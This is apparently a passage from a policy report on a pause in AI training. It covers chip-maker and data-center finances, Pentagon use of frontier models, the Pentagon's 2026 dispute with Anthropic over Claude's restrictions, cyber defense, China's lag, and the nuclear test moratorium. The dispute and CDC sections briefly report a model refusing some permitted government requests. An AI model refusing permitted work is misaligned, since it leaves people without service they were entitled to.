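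Nvidia would still owe TSMC and the memory makers money under existing contracts, so they would be protected at first. They would suffer later, when Nvidia signed no new contracts. Nvidia has committed only $92 billion for the fiscal year after next, so the suppliers are counting on orders it has not yet placed.

A pause by one developer would probably not cause such a fall, since its rivals would want the chips, but a freeze by every American developer could. Nvidia already assumes no sales of data-center compute chips to China in its forecast, so Chinese developers who continued training would not make up for the loss unless governments relaxed export controls. The Berkeley group's switch to inference-only chips would give chip makers plenty of new business if they could redesign their products quickly, but it would make existing chips nearly worthless.

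### Who has financed the data centers

The large cloud companies are the biggest buyers of Nvidia's chips, and they still pay for most of their building from their own income. IRIB News reports that Amazon planned to invest about $220 billion in 2026 and Meta $130 billion to $145 billion. Together with Alphabet, Google's parent company, they planned to invest $545 billion to $570 billion. Microsoft's plans cover a different period because its financial year starts in July.

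An equity analyst quoted in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate in cash. They would have to cover the difference by borrowing, selling shares or drawing on savings.

A freeze could bring these four companies some relief. Cutting their planned investment by a third would close the $600 billion gap, as long as their other income held up, and they could use the savings to pay down debt. But chip makers, builders and power-equipment companies would lose $600 billion in sales from the cut.

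Smaller cloud companies such as Lambda, which rents out Nvidia chips, are in a weaker position because they often have little income besides the rent AI developers have promised them. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by IRIB News, reported that Lambda's uncompleted orders rose from $15 billion in June to $50 billion in September, and that it was raising up to $4 billion from investors at a valuation of $14.5 billion. Anthropic has a contract worth about $41.3 billion with Lambda. If the September total included that contract, Anthropic accounted for more than four-fifths of it. Either Anthropic or Lambda can cancel most of the contract if Lambda fails to secure its building in time.

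A lender to such a company usually relies on the customer's rent and the resale value of the chips for protection. A training freeze could weaken both. If a developer stopped paying, the lender would have to sell the chips while other developers were also trying to sell theirs. An older loan on a well-known company's building would be much safer, because the building and its power connection keep their value even when the chips lose theirs.

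Nvidia has taken on some of the lenders' risk. Its guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion, of which $105 billion backs the credit of a data-center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use under 20-year leases. It has also agreed to as much as $32 billion in conditional arrangements with companies that rent out its chips. If a long freeze left OpenAI unable to pay its rent, Nvidia might have to pay on the Ohio guarantees just as its sales were falling. Lenders to the Ohio campus are safer than most, but part of their protection comes from the company that a freeze would hit first.

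No single set of accounts shows the total exposure. Some of the debt is owed by cloud companies, some by companies set up to own a single site, and some takes the form of long leases that work much like loans. A bank could have lent to several of these borrowers without noticing that one or two AI developers ultimately pay all of them.

### Warnings from official bodies and the effect on growth

The International Monetary Fund has warned of a "triple whammy" if AI proves less profitable than expected, according to Yeni Safak. Share prices would fall, borrowers would struggle to repay their debts, and companies would not receive the revenue they had promised one another. Google and Amazon are especially exposed to all three, because they own shares in Anthropic, sell it compute and resell its models. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in October 2025 that the risk of a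 sharp market correction had increased, and singled out the high valuations of technology companies focused on AI.

These warnings concern disappointing profits. In the IMF's scenario, businesses find that AI is not worth much and stop paying for it. But during a freeze, they might keep paying for models that work, so cloud companies would still receive rent for chips in use. Share prices could fall just as far, but fewer borrowers would default.

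A freeze would also affect the wider American economy through investment. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former adviser to President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. Without it, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent.

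His figure is an upper estimate of what AI contributed. The category includes ordinary computers and business software, and the United States imports many of the chips and servers. Statisticians add an imported server to investment and subtract it as an import, so buying one does not directly add to American output. The money and workers that went into data centers might otherwise have gone to other uses.

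Investment adds to growth only when it rises, which makes growth as sensitive as chip orders. If companies invested the same amount next year as this year, building sites would be just as busy, but the investment would add nothing to growth. If spending in Furman's category fell by a quarter, output would be 1 percent lower before allowing for imports, or half a percent lower if half of the lost spending would have gone abroad. A fall of that size could turn a slow year into a recession. It would hurt many people who had never used AI, such as electricians who wire data centers, and a promise to keep existing models running would not help them.

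### The DeepSeek fall of January 2025

Doubts about training demand have already caused one sell-off. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model, which performed close to the best American systems. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, and investors concluded that developers might need far fewer chips. Constellation Energy, a power producer that expected to supply data centers, lost about a fifth of its value the same day.

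DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covered only the final training run. It left out earlier research and experiments, the kind of work that used nine-tenths of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Investors misread the figure by comparing it with other companies' entire budgets.

Chip orders did not fall. Within two weeks, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had confirmed or raised their investment plans. Nvidia's shares regained most of the loss by late February, fell again in the spring during a tariff dispute, and reached a new record in June. Its data-center revenue was $51.2 billion in the quarter ending in October 2025 and has more than doubled since.

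Supporters of a training-only pause can fairly say that investors' first reaction was far too pessimistic. Cheaper training did not reduce demand for chips, partly because developers used the savings to train more and partly because better, cheaper models attracted more users. The fall in Nvidia's shares did not stop any existing AI service.

The shares' recovery is a poor guide to a freeze, however, because it came from continued orders. DeepSeek's release gave rivals a reason to train more, which a freeze would forbid. Investors would be right to expect fewer orders for at least some months, and the shares would probably stay down until investors could see how much inference had grown.

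Investors would also need to know how long the freeze would last and whether sales would resume before it ended. If the freeze freed half of operators' compute and use grew by half each year, operators would fill their idle chips after 21 months. From then on, they would need to expand by half each year, even if the freeze were still in place. If use grew by only 10 percent a year, they would not need to expand for over seven years.

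## US military and intelligence use of the newest models

A training freeze would reduce chip makers' sales because their customers could manage with the chips they already had. Armed forces have less reason to feel safe with the models they already have. An intelligence analyst can be worse off with software that works exactly as it did last year if the enemy's has improved. A promise to keep existing services running is therefore less useful to armed forces than to civilian users.

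The best evidence comes from the United States, where the Defense Department has published its rules for adopting AI and spent most of 2026 removing a model that its analysts were using in a war.

### What defense and intelligence agencies run

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set out in its January AI strategy to give its three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models through a platform called GenAI.mil. The department reports that more than 1.6 million people used the platform in its first six months and sent it tens of millions of prompts. Even 90 million prompts would average only 56 per user, or about two a week. Most of these people have probably used it for small jobs such as drafting a memo or looking up a rule.

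Much of the intelligence work runs on the Maven Smart System, a data platform that the software company Palantir operates for the Pentagon. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of a BBC report, describes how Maven worked with Anthropic's Claude. After analysts went through satellite images and drone footage, Claude and other language models helped them pick out possible targets and draft one-page reports for their superiors. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot added to existing software than like an agent, and that it was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

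Intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Its terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

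The table sorts these uses by what they need from a model. The last column is a judgment and assumes that every country pauses.

| Use | What it needs | Effect of a universal pause |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | Drafting, search and summaries | Small |
| Intelligence analysis | Sorting images and text, writing short reports | Small at first, growing as the model's knowledge ages |
| Agents for managing a battle | Reliable work over many steps | Possibly large, if today's models make too many mistakes |
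| Finding and repairing software flaws | A model at least as good as the attackers' | Small if nobody cheats |

The strategy's plans for battle management depend most clearly on newer models. It calls for agents that help "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. If he is right, a pause would keep fully autonomous weapons built on these models out of reach, which many supporters of a pause would welcome.

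For everything else, the department is far from using up what today's models can do. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, thinks it has historically deployed too little AI. An unnamed official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. GenAI.mil could not connect to the official's inbox or to other programs, and the official could not build agents with it, although the department counts hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform. One person's estimate is weak evidence about a department of three million people, but the department could close a twelvefold gap during a pause if the gap comes from how it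 installs a model.

### The 30-day rule

In the January strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He directed the chief digital and AI officer to agree a schedule with suppliers that allows the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases.

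The rule applies to the office that deals with suppliers and, through it, to the suppliers. It doesn't order any unit to switch models or set a penalty for missing the date. It is still a sharp change. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that Microsoft took 18 months to bring GPT-4 to its cloud for top-secret work.

President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, signed in October 2024, told defense and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster. It set deadlines for testing, procurement reform and rules on risk, but none for putting a newly released model into service. Its accompanying rules forbade some uses, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Hegseth's strategy, by contrast, states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

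The 30-day rule would have no effect under a universal pause, since no developer would release a more capable model, but it would hurt a company that paused alone. If Anthropic held back a model for a year while OpenAI and Google kept delivering theirs, the Pentagon would have a written reason to buy from them instead. Michael has said he regrets that the department once relied on a single model, because its supplier might have failed to keep up with the frontier. His concern was a supplier falling behind its competitors, which could not happen if they had all stopped.

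### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The Pentagon had good reason to value Claude. Anthropic was the first frontier model developer to work on classified networks, and the government cleared it for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, and the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop those as well. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a national security designation the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He said he might instead invoke the Defense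 Production Act, which would treat Claude as essential to national security and let him compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the military six months to phase them out. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the American operation still used Claude.

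| Date in 2026 | Claude at the Pentagon | In the courts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | The department orders removal within 180 days | |
| March 9 | | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
| March 17 | An official says the replacement will take over a month to begin | |
| Late March | | The California judge blocks the government-wide ban for now |
| April 8 | | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the Pentagon's label |
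| August 27 | | The California judge rules for Anthropic |
| September 10 | About 90 percent of the work has moved | |
| September 25 | | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Early October | The department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products | |
| October 13 | | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| November 18 | | The government opposes a rehearing |

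Anthropic had to sue twice because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how they differ. One law covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Judge Rita Lin in California found that it did not apply to an American company openly enforcing its contract terms. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Lin noted that Anthropic could not access Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect.

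The other law covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that, regardless of its motive, Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse some tasks. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the department could reasonably fear that a critical defense system would "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop saboteurs and that the ruling would let the Pentagon threaten any contractor that rejected its terms.

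Anthropic similarly argues in its petition for a rehearing that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The full court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

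Until then both rulings stand. The Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and its contractors' defense work, but civilian agencies can use it, and so can contractors in their other work. On November 20 Michael still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities", its supply chain or anything else Anthropic refuses to do. That is narrower than the department's October statement that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

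### Seven months to replace one model

The March 6 removal order required staff to finish "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department took seven months, finishing about a month after the September 2 deadline, even though OpenAI, Google and xAI were willing to supply replacements.

Some of the difficulty was technical. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran. According to the Air Force Times, developers inside the department stood to lose agents they had built to sift large amounts of data. They would have had to rebuild these for another model, much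 as the insurer with its eleven categories of claims would have to rewrite its instructions. Kahn told the BBC that such tools are not just "plug and play" and can be hard to remove once an organization has built them in.

But the seven months probably overstate the technical difficulty, because not everyone was in a hurry. The chief information officer of one federal agency told the Air Force Times that the agency would go slowly because it hoped the two sides would settle. The department kept negotiating after the ban and told Anthropic "we are very close here", according to the court in California.

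Accounts of the last months also conflict. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". La Nación's *Es oficial*, another account of the BBC report, cites former officials and contractors who said that the Pentagon was still using Claude for intelligence work and operations against Iran a week before its October announcement. Both could be true if the last tenth of the work included some of the most sensitive tasks. Otherwise, Michael was too optimistic; he had written the memorandum justifying the ban and had reason to make the move look easy.

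He also claims that the change was an improvement, saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. The department has published no measurements to confirm this, but it is plausible because the models that replaced Claude were newer than the one many users had started with.

If Anthropic had instead stopped training new models on February 27 and the Pentagon had kept its existing ones, analysts working on Iran would have had the same tool throughout the war, and nobody would have had to rebuild an agent. By September that tool might have been weaker than ChatGPT, but the department could have added ChatGPT at its own pace. Losing the existing service forced the department to switch during combat.

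In April, an appeals court declined to manage how the Defense Department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. The decision suggests that judges would be similarly reluctant to support any pause law that appeared to take working tools from soldiers. A training-only pause is much easier to defend on this ground.

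A model that is no longer being trained can still cause problems for a military customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. Such fixes may require post-training, which a strict pause could forbid. In that case, the refusals that worried Judge Katsas would remain until the pause ended, although the department could test the model once and know that it would not change.

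### Cyber defense

Cyber defense is the hardest case for the claim that a training-only pause leaves existing users undisturbed. While a dentist's letters get no worse when someone else buys a better model, a power company's defenses do, because the same kind of model that finds weak points in its software for its own engineers can find them for an intruder.

The Pentagon values new models enough that it sought access to Anthropic's newest, Mythos, while removing the Claude it already had. In May, two months after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a risk, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it was particularly good at finding and patching flaws, and said the whole government was handling it. Pentagon employees used Mythos throughout the dispute, according to the BBC's sources. In August the court in California observed that the government was still discussing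 work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive areas.

A contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, provides evidence that better systems help defenders. Automated systems built on language models had to find and repair flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software. In the semifinal, in August 2024, the systems found little more than a third of the flaws. In the final a year later, they found most of the flaws and repaired most of those they found. The teams had also improved their own software between the rounds, so newer models account for only part of the gain.

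That does not settle whether a pause would hurt defenders, because a universal pause would also stop attackers' models from improving. Suppose, using invented numbers, that today's best model can find 1,000 flaws in a hospital group's software, the staff repair 20 a week, and new code adds 5 a week.

- **Universal pause.** Nobody's model improves, so the backlog shrinks by 15 a week and is gone after 67 weeks. After that, an attacker with the same model finds almost nothing.
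- **No pause.** A better model arrives every six months and reveals 300 flaws that earlier ones missed, or about 11.5 a week. The backlog shrinks by only 3.5 a week, and clearing it takes more than five years.

Better models could also speed up repairs. If the staff could repair 40 flaws a week with the new models, they would clear the backlog in about 43 weeks, sooner than in a pause. Whether a pause helps defenders therefore depends on whether finding flaws or repairing them is the bottleneck. The flaw OpenAI's agents found in Brotli suggests that repair often is, since the corrected code had sat unreleased for months. As long as such delays are common, a universal pause would probably help defenders more than it hurt them.

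A pause by the United States alone would be much worse for the military and intelligence agencies. Chinese developers would catch up with the frozen American models and then pass them, and many publish their models' weights. A criminal could download one of these models and use it to attack an American hospital that still used an older one. The hospital could download the same Chinese model to defend itself, but the Pentagon, which just expelled an American supplier over its terms of use, could hardly run a Chinese model on a classified network.

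Legislators could try to exempt training for defense, but the exemption would be hard to limit to that purpose, since a model that finds flaws to repair can also find flaws to attack. The American government would want to use models for both. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, and no rival government would believe that an exempted American model was only for repairs. A more modest measure would give hospitals, power companies and software makers early access to strong models that developers had trained but not yet released when the pause began. This would require no new training.

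### How long China would need to catch up

The objection that a US-only pause would give China the lead depends on how long China would take to catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capabilities at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States paused. It expects the longer time because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a pause would give China fewer new ones to use.

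The estimate implies something about how fast China can move by itself. Let *L* be China's lag, in months of progress at the pace the frontier was moving before the pause. If Chinese developers then advance at a fraction *r* of that pace, they draw level after

*T* = *L* / *r*

months. A lag of four months and a catch-up time of twelve imply that they would move at a third of the old pace. A lag of eight months implies two-thirds. The last row uses the upper end of Amodei's estimate of the American lead.

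| Chinese lag | At the old pace | At two-thirds of it | At half | At a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | 36 months |

A year is therefore a reasonable central guess, with a range from a few months to three years.

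Two things could shorten China's lag. The AI Futures Project concedes that American companies' security could not withstand a determined government, so Chinese spies might steal a finished model and eliminate the lag at once. Export controls on chips might also restrain Chinese developers less than Washington hopes. Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher in international relations, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that within a year of tighter controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips that the controls should have blocked, for a Huawei phone.

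The American lead could also last longer if American developers have made distillation much harder, as one LessWrong commenter on Anthropic's delay believes, because Chinese companies may then already be slowing down. American companies could also spend the pause improving their security, so that less leaked. The AI Futures Project suggests that such a pause might even leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of capability than racing would. The group supports a slowdown and so has reason to find this argument persuasive, but it is right that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model.

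The United States could not pause for the whole year, because a new model takes time to train and test. If that takes five months, as in the earlier example of Anthropic's delay, and the Pentagon takes its 30 days, American developers would have to resume training after about six months to have a better model in military use when China caught up. Washington would also have to know how far Chinese laboratories had come, and they could hide their best work.

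Leading in AI development is different from leading in military use of AI. GPT-4 took 18 months to reach the top-secret cloud, more than twice the AI Futures Project's highest estimate of the American lead. Cutting that delay to 30 days would give soldiers a new model 17 months sooner, which would more than offset a one-year pause. But the gain comes only once, and China's military can shorten its own delays too.

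China's military has not waited for the newest models either. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to it had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, for intelligence work and to support operational decisions. An American pause on training would not have taken that model away, nor would it take away the Chinese open-weight models available now, which the military can adapt without a supplier's permission.

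### Does stopping the frontier slow those who copy it?

Supporters of a US-only pause argue that it would also slow China down, because American companies would have weaker models for Chinese companies to distill, and worse algorithms and models to steal, than if they had raced ahead.

The reply is right about progress beyond the best existing models, but not about the gap between those models and the ones behind them. A training-only pause leaves the best released models on sale, so a Chinese company can keep collecting their answers and training on them. The AI Futures Project's rule that all compute must serve outside customers would make those answers cheaper and more plentiful. Chinese companies would keep copying until they had learned what they could from the American models, and only then would they have to rely on their own ideas.

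China might therefore catch up in less than a year and then pull ahead slowly. That would be better for the Pentagon than if China caught up later but pulled ahead quickly, because the Pentagon would face an opponent with only slightly better models in the first months after losing its lead. Developers could lengthen this period by checking customers more carefully and limiting bulk purchases, though this would somewhat inconvenience legitimate users.

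### Pausing alone or together

The AI Futures Project thinks a US-only pause can gain about a year, and an agreement with China could gain years and potentially decades. It still favors the United States starting alone if necessary, because China might follow voluntarily, the experience would help in designing a later agreement, and American developers could speed up again if China came close to dominating.

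Amir doubts that either government would join a pause. He asks whether Washington would accept a freeze it could not confirm Beijing was honoring, and whether Beijing would pause while American companies held the lead. He has more faith in restraints that help a country whatever its rival does, such as requiring a human to authorize lethal force. His doubt about trust is fair, and it is why the written plans depend so heavily on inspection. The American lead might make Beijing reluctant, but a country that is behind also has good reason to welcome a halt that stops the leader from getting further ahead.

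A joint pause suits armed forces much better than a one-sided pause. Both sides would keep their current models and compete on how well they used them. Hegseth's strategy claims an American advantage in such a contest, citing two decades of operational data that no other military can match.

A joint pause with a rival government could disrupt existing services more than a pause by the United States alone. The US government could put auditors inside its own companies, but two governments that distrusted each other would need stronger proof that neither was training new models. If they had prepared nothing, the AI Futures Project warns, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. Ordinary users, such as a dentist who uses a model to write letters, would then lose service. The military would be in a worse position, because its classified data centers are where a rival would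 most suspect hidden training and where the military would least want foreign inspectors. The group suggests developing verification tools beforehand, above all a way to convert existing chips so that they can run models but not train them.

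## The halt to nuclear test explosions, with the weapons kept in service

Armed forces have long experience with a joint freeze on development. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since September 1992 but has kept its nuclear weapons deployed throughout. The other large nuclear powers stopped testing within a few years and also kept their weapons.

A test explosion destroys a weapon to find out whether its design works, so a country that stops testing can still build as many copies of a proven design as it wants. A training run, by contrast, produces the model itself. But a halt to either blocks the usual route to new designs while existing ones stay in use.

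### How the tests stopped

By its own count, the United States carried out 1,054 test explosions from 1945 to 1992, or about 22 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). A 1963 treaty moved the tests underground, and a 1974 treaty limited each one to the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. In 1992 Congress passed a law that began a temporary moratorium and barred underground tests after September 30, 1996, unless another country tested after that date. Several countries have, so the law no longer forbids American tests. The halt has continued because every president since has chosen to keep it.

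| Country | Last confirmed test | Position on the 1996 test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1990 | Ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 |
| United Kingdom | 1991 | Ratified |
| United States | 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| France | 1996 | Ratified |
| China | 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| India | 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 2017 | Not signed |
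| Israel | None confirmed | Signed, not ratified |

The United States stopped testing more than three years before France and almost four years before China. France used that time to run a last series of tests in the Pacific, and China finished its tests about two months before the test ban treaty opened for signature. Developers who knew the starting date of a training pause would have the same reason to rush through one more run.

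China's decision is also relevant to Muhammad Amir's doubt that Beijing would accept an AI pause while American companies led. China had carried out only about 45 tests by 1996, a small fraction of the American total, but it still stopped. It probably judged that the weapons it had were enough to deter an attack. A Chinese AI laboratory that is six months behind may not think its existing models are good enough.

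### A treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only when 44 countries named in the text have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The nine countries are Egypt, Iran and the seven that the table lists as not signed, not ratified or withdrawn. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia withdrew its ratification to match the American position and promised not to test as long as the United States did not, according to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026).

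Even so, 188 countries have signed the treaty. The Arms Control Association (2025), a Washington group that supports it, says that signing legally binds a country to respect the treaty's central purpose. But nobody can demand an inspection of a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect.

The treaty forbids any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Whether a reaction sustains itself depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. If *k* is 0.9, each generation is smaller than the last, and one fission leads to about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total before the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the hundredth generation is about 12,500 times as large as the first. Scientists may therefore compress plutonium with ordinary explosives as long as *k* stays below 1. They call these subcritical experiments, and the United States had carried out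 34 by August 2025.

Governments have argued for decades about what counts as a nuclear test explosion. According to CSIS's *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?*, a very small explosion may leave no noticeable seismic trace yet give useful data on a weapon's design or on how its material ages. Much of the dispute over a training pause would concern similar borderline work, such as reinforcement learning on an existing model.

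The treaty organization's monitoring network is operating, although the treaty has not entered into force. The organization's head, Robert Floyd, described the network in Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). The network will have 337 stations and laboratories, more than 90 percent of which are ready, and it picks up vibrations in the ground, sounds in the air and sea, and radioactive particles. It can detect explosions anywhere on Earth down to 500 tons, a thirtieth of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Russia still runs the 32 facilities on its territory and sends their data to Vienna, although it has withdrawn its ratification of the treaty.

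### Keeping old weapons working

When the tests stopped, the United States needed another way to know that its warheads would work. A directive President Clinton signed in 1993 led to the Stockpile Stewardship Program. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, runs the program in a yearly cycle.

For surveillance, technicians take a sample of warheads out of service, dismantle them and look for corrosion, cracks and chemical changes. They also fit some with harmless substitutes for the nuclear material and drop or launch them. Some parts age predictably. About 5.5 percent of a warhead's tritium, a form of hydrogen that strengthens the explosion, decays each year, so about half would remain after 12 years if it were not replaced.

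Scientists use supercomputer simulations to calculate how an aged or altered part would affect the explosion. They can check their programs against data from past tests, which PBS describes as a particular American advantage. A country that had never tested would have very little to check its programs against.

Subcritical experiments show how old plutonium behaves under pressure. At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers produce tiny fusion reactions that resemble part of what happens inside a hydrogen bomb. If the measurements differ from the computer simulation, scientists correct the simulation.

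In a life extension, engineers replace parts that have aged too much with copies or updated equivalents, then return the warhead to service for decades.

Each year, the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command judge whether each type of weapon is still safe and reliable. They report through the Secretaries of Energy and Defense to the president and Congress. If they found an urgent problem that only a test could settle, the government would tell the president and Congress without waiting for the yearly report.

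For 34 years, no president has ordered a test in response to such a problem. In August 2024 the head of NNSA said there were "no technical reasons" to test. Brandon Williams, who later succeeded her, told senators at his April 2025 confirmation hearing that he "would not advise testing", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*. She was judging a program she ran, he had not yet taken it over, and outsiders cannot see the classified details. But Williams's testimony is more convincing because the president who nominated him called for tests six months later.

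The program itself shows some signs of wear. GAO, Congress's audit office, notes that many of the program's scientific facilities are decades old and wants NNSA to update its overall assessment of its needs.

A frozen AI model would be much easier to keep in service than a warhead that nobody can set off to check that it still works. The developer can run the model a million times a day and see exactly what it does, and the model's weights don't corrode as a warhead's parts can.

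### What the upkeep costs

Congress gave NNSA $20.4 billion for weapons work in the 2026 budget year, and another law added $3.9 billion, most of it for the same year. The agency asked for $27.4 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), but the House Appropriations Committee proposed $22.1 billion. PBS reports an official estimate that maintaining and upgrading the whole American arsenal will cost nearly $1 trillion over ten years.

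Doing without tests costs far less than these totals. The research and certification work that replaced them received $3.3 billion of the 2026 funding, or about 16 percent. Much of the rest would be needed even if the country still tested, and a growing part pays for new weapons.

Almost half of the increase requested for 2027 is for factories. The United States stopped mass-producing plutonium pits, the cores that start the explosion, when its Colorado plant ended production in 1989. NNSA now wants to be making 80 a year as close to 2030 as possible. No test ban required the country to give up this capacity, and restoring it is expensive. A long AI pause could have the same weakness if developers stopped making spare parts for old chips or lost the engineers who knew how to serve an old model.

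### Better weapons without explosions

The United States kept improving its weapons during the halt. The B61 family of bombs dates to the 1960s. To make one version, the B61-12, engineers reused nuclear parts from an older bomb and added a guided tail so that it lands closer to its target.

Accuracy can replace a great deal of explosive power. The distance *r* at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield *Y*:

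*r* ∝ *Y*^(1/3).

Against a buried bunker, halving a bomb's miss distance helps about as much as doubling *r*, which takes 2³ = 8 times the yield. A better tail can therefore help about as much as an eightfold increase in yield, and developing one doesn't require a nuclear explosion.

The United States has also changed the yields of some weapons. By early 2020 the Navy had deployed a less powerful version of an existing submarine warhead. In May 2025 NNSA finished the first B61-13, a bomb that combines an older nuclear design with the guidance and safety features of the B61-12 and is more powerful than the B61-12. Williams (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that the bomb was finished almost a year early, and that NNSA would no longer be "solely" a scientific stewardship organization but one focused on producing weapons. The agency is running seven warhead programs at once, including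 one for the W93, a planned submarine warhead that its designers intend to certify using data on designs tested before 1992.

The table sets these changes beside what developers could do during a training-only pause.

| Nuclear weapons without test explosions | AI without new pretraining |
|---|---|
| Replacing aged parts | Repairs, misuse filters, fresh reference data |
| A guided tail on an old bomb | Better scaffolding around a released model |
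| More copies of a proven warhead | More inference for customers |
| Subcritical experiments and simulation | Small training experiments |
| A new warhead close to tested designs | Post-training that raises general ability |

The last row is the contentious one in both columns. Some analysts worry that new warhead designs will lead to demands for tests, because engineers trust a simulation less the further a design departs from those already tested. A military planner might accept a new tail fin based on calculations but want a test of a new core. The comparison does not hold for AI, because running models is legal during the pause. A developer can test a post-trained model as thoroughly as it likes, so doubts about reliability would not hold back improvement.

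AI can also gain more than nuclear weapons could from the improvements that remain allowed. Better guidance stops mattering much once a bomb lands within a few meters of a bunker. Nobody knows the limit of the gains from longer reasoning and better software, but judging by recent results, they are large. Customers who rely on upgrades would therefore lose less from a pretraining freeze than the armed forces lost from the end of testing. For the same reason, the nuclear record is discouraging for anyone who wants the pause to stop capabilities from advancing.

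### Pressure to test again

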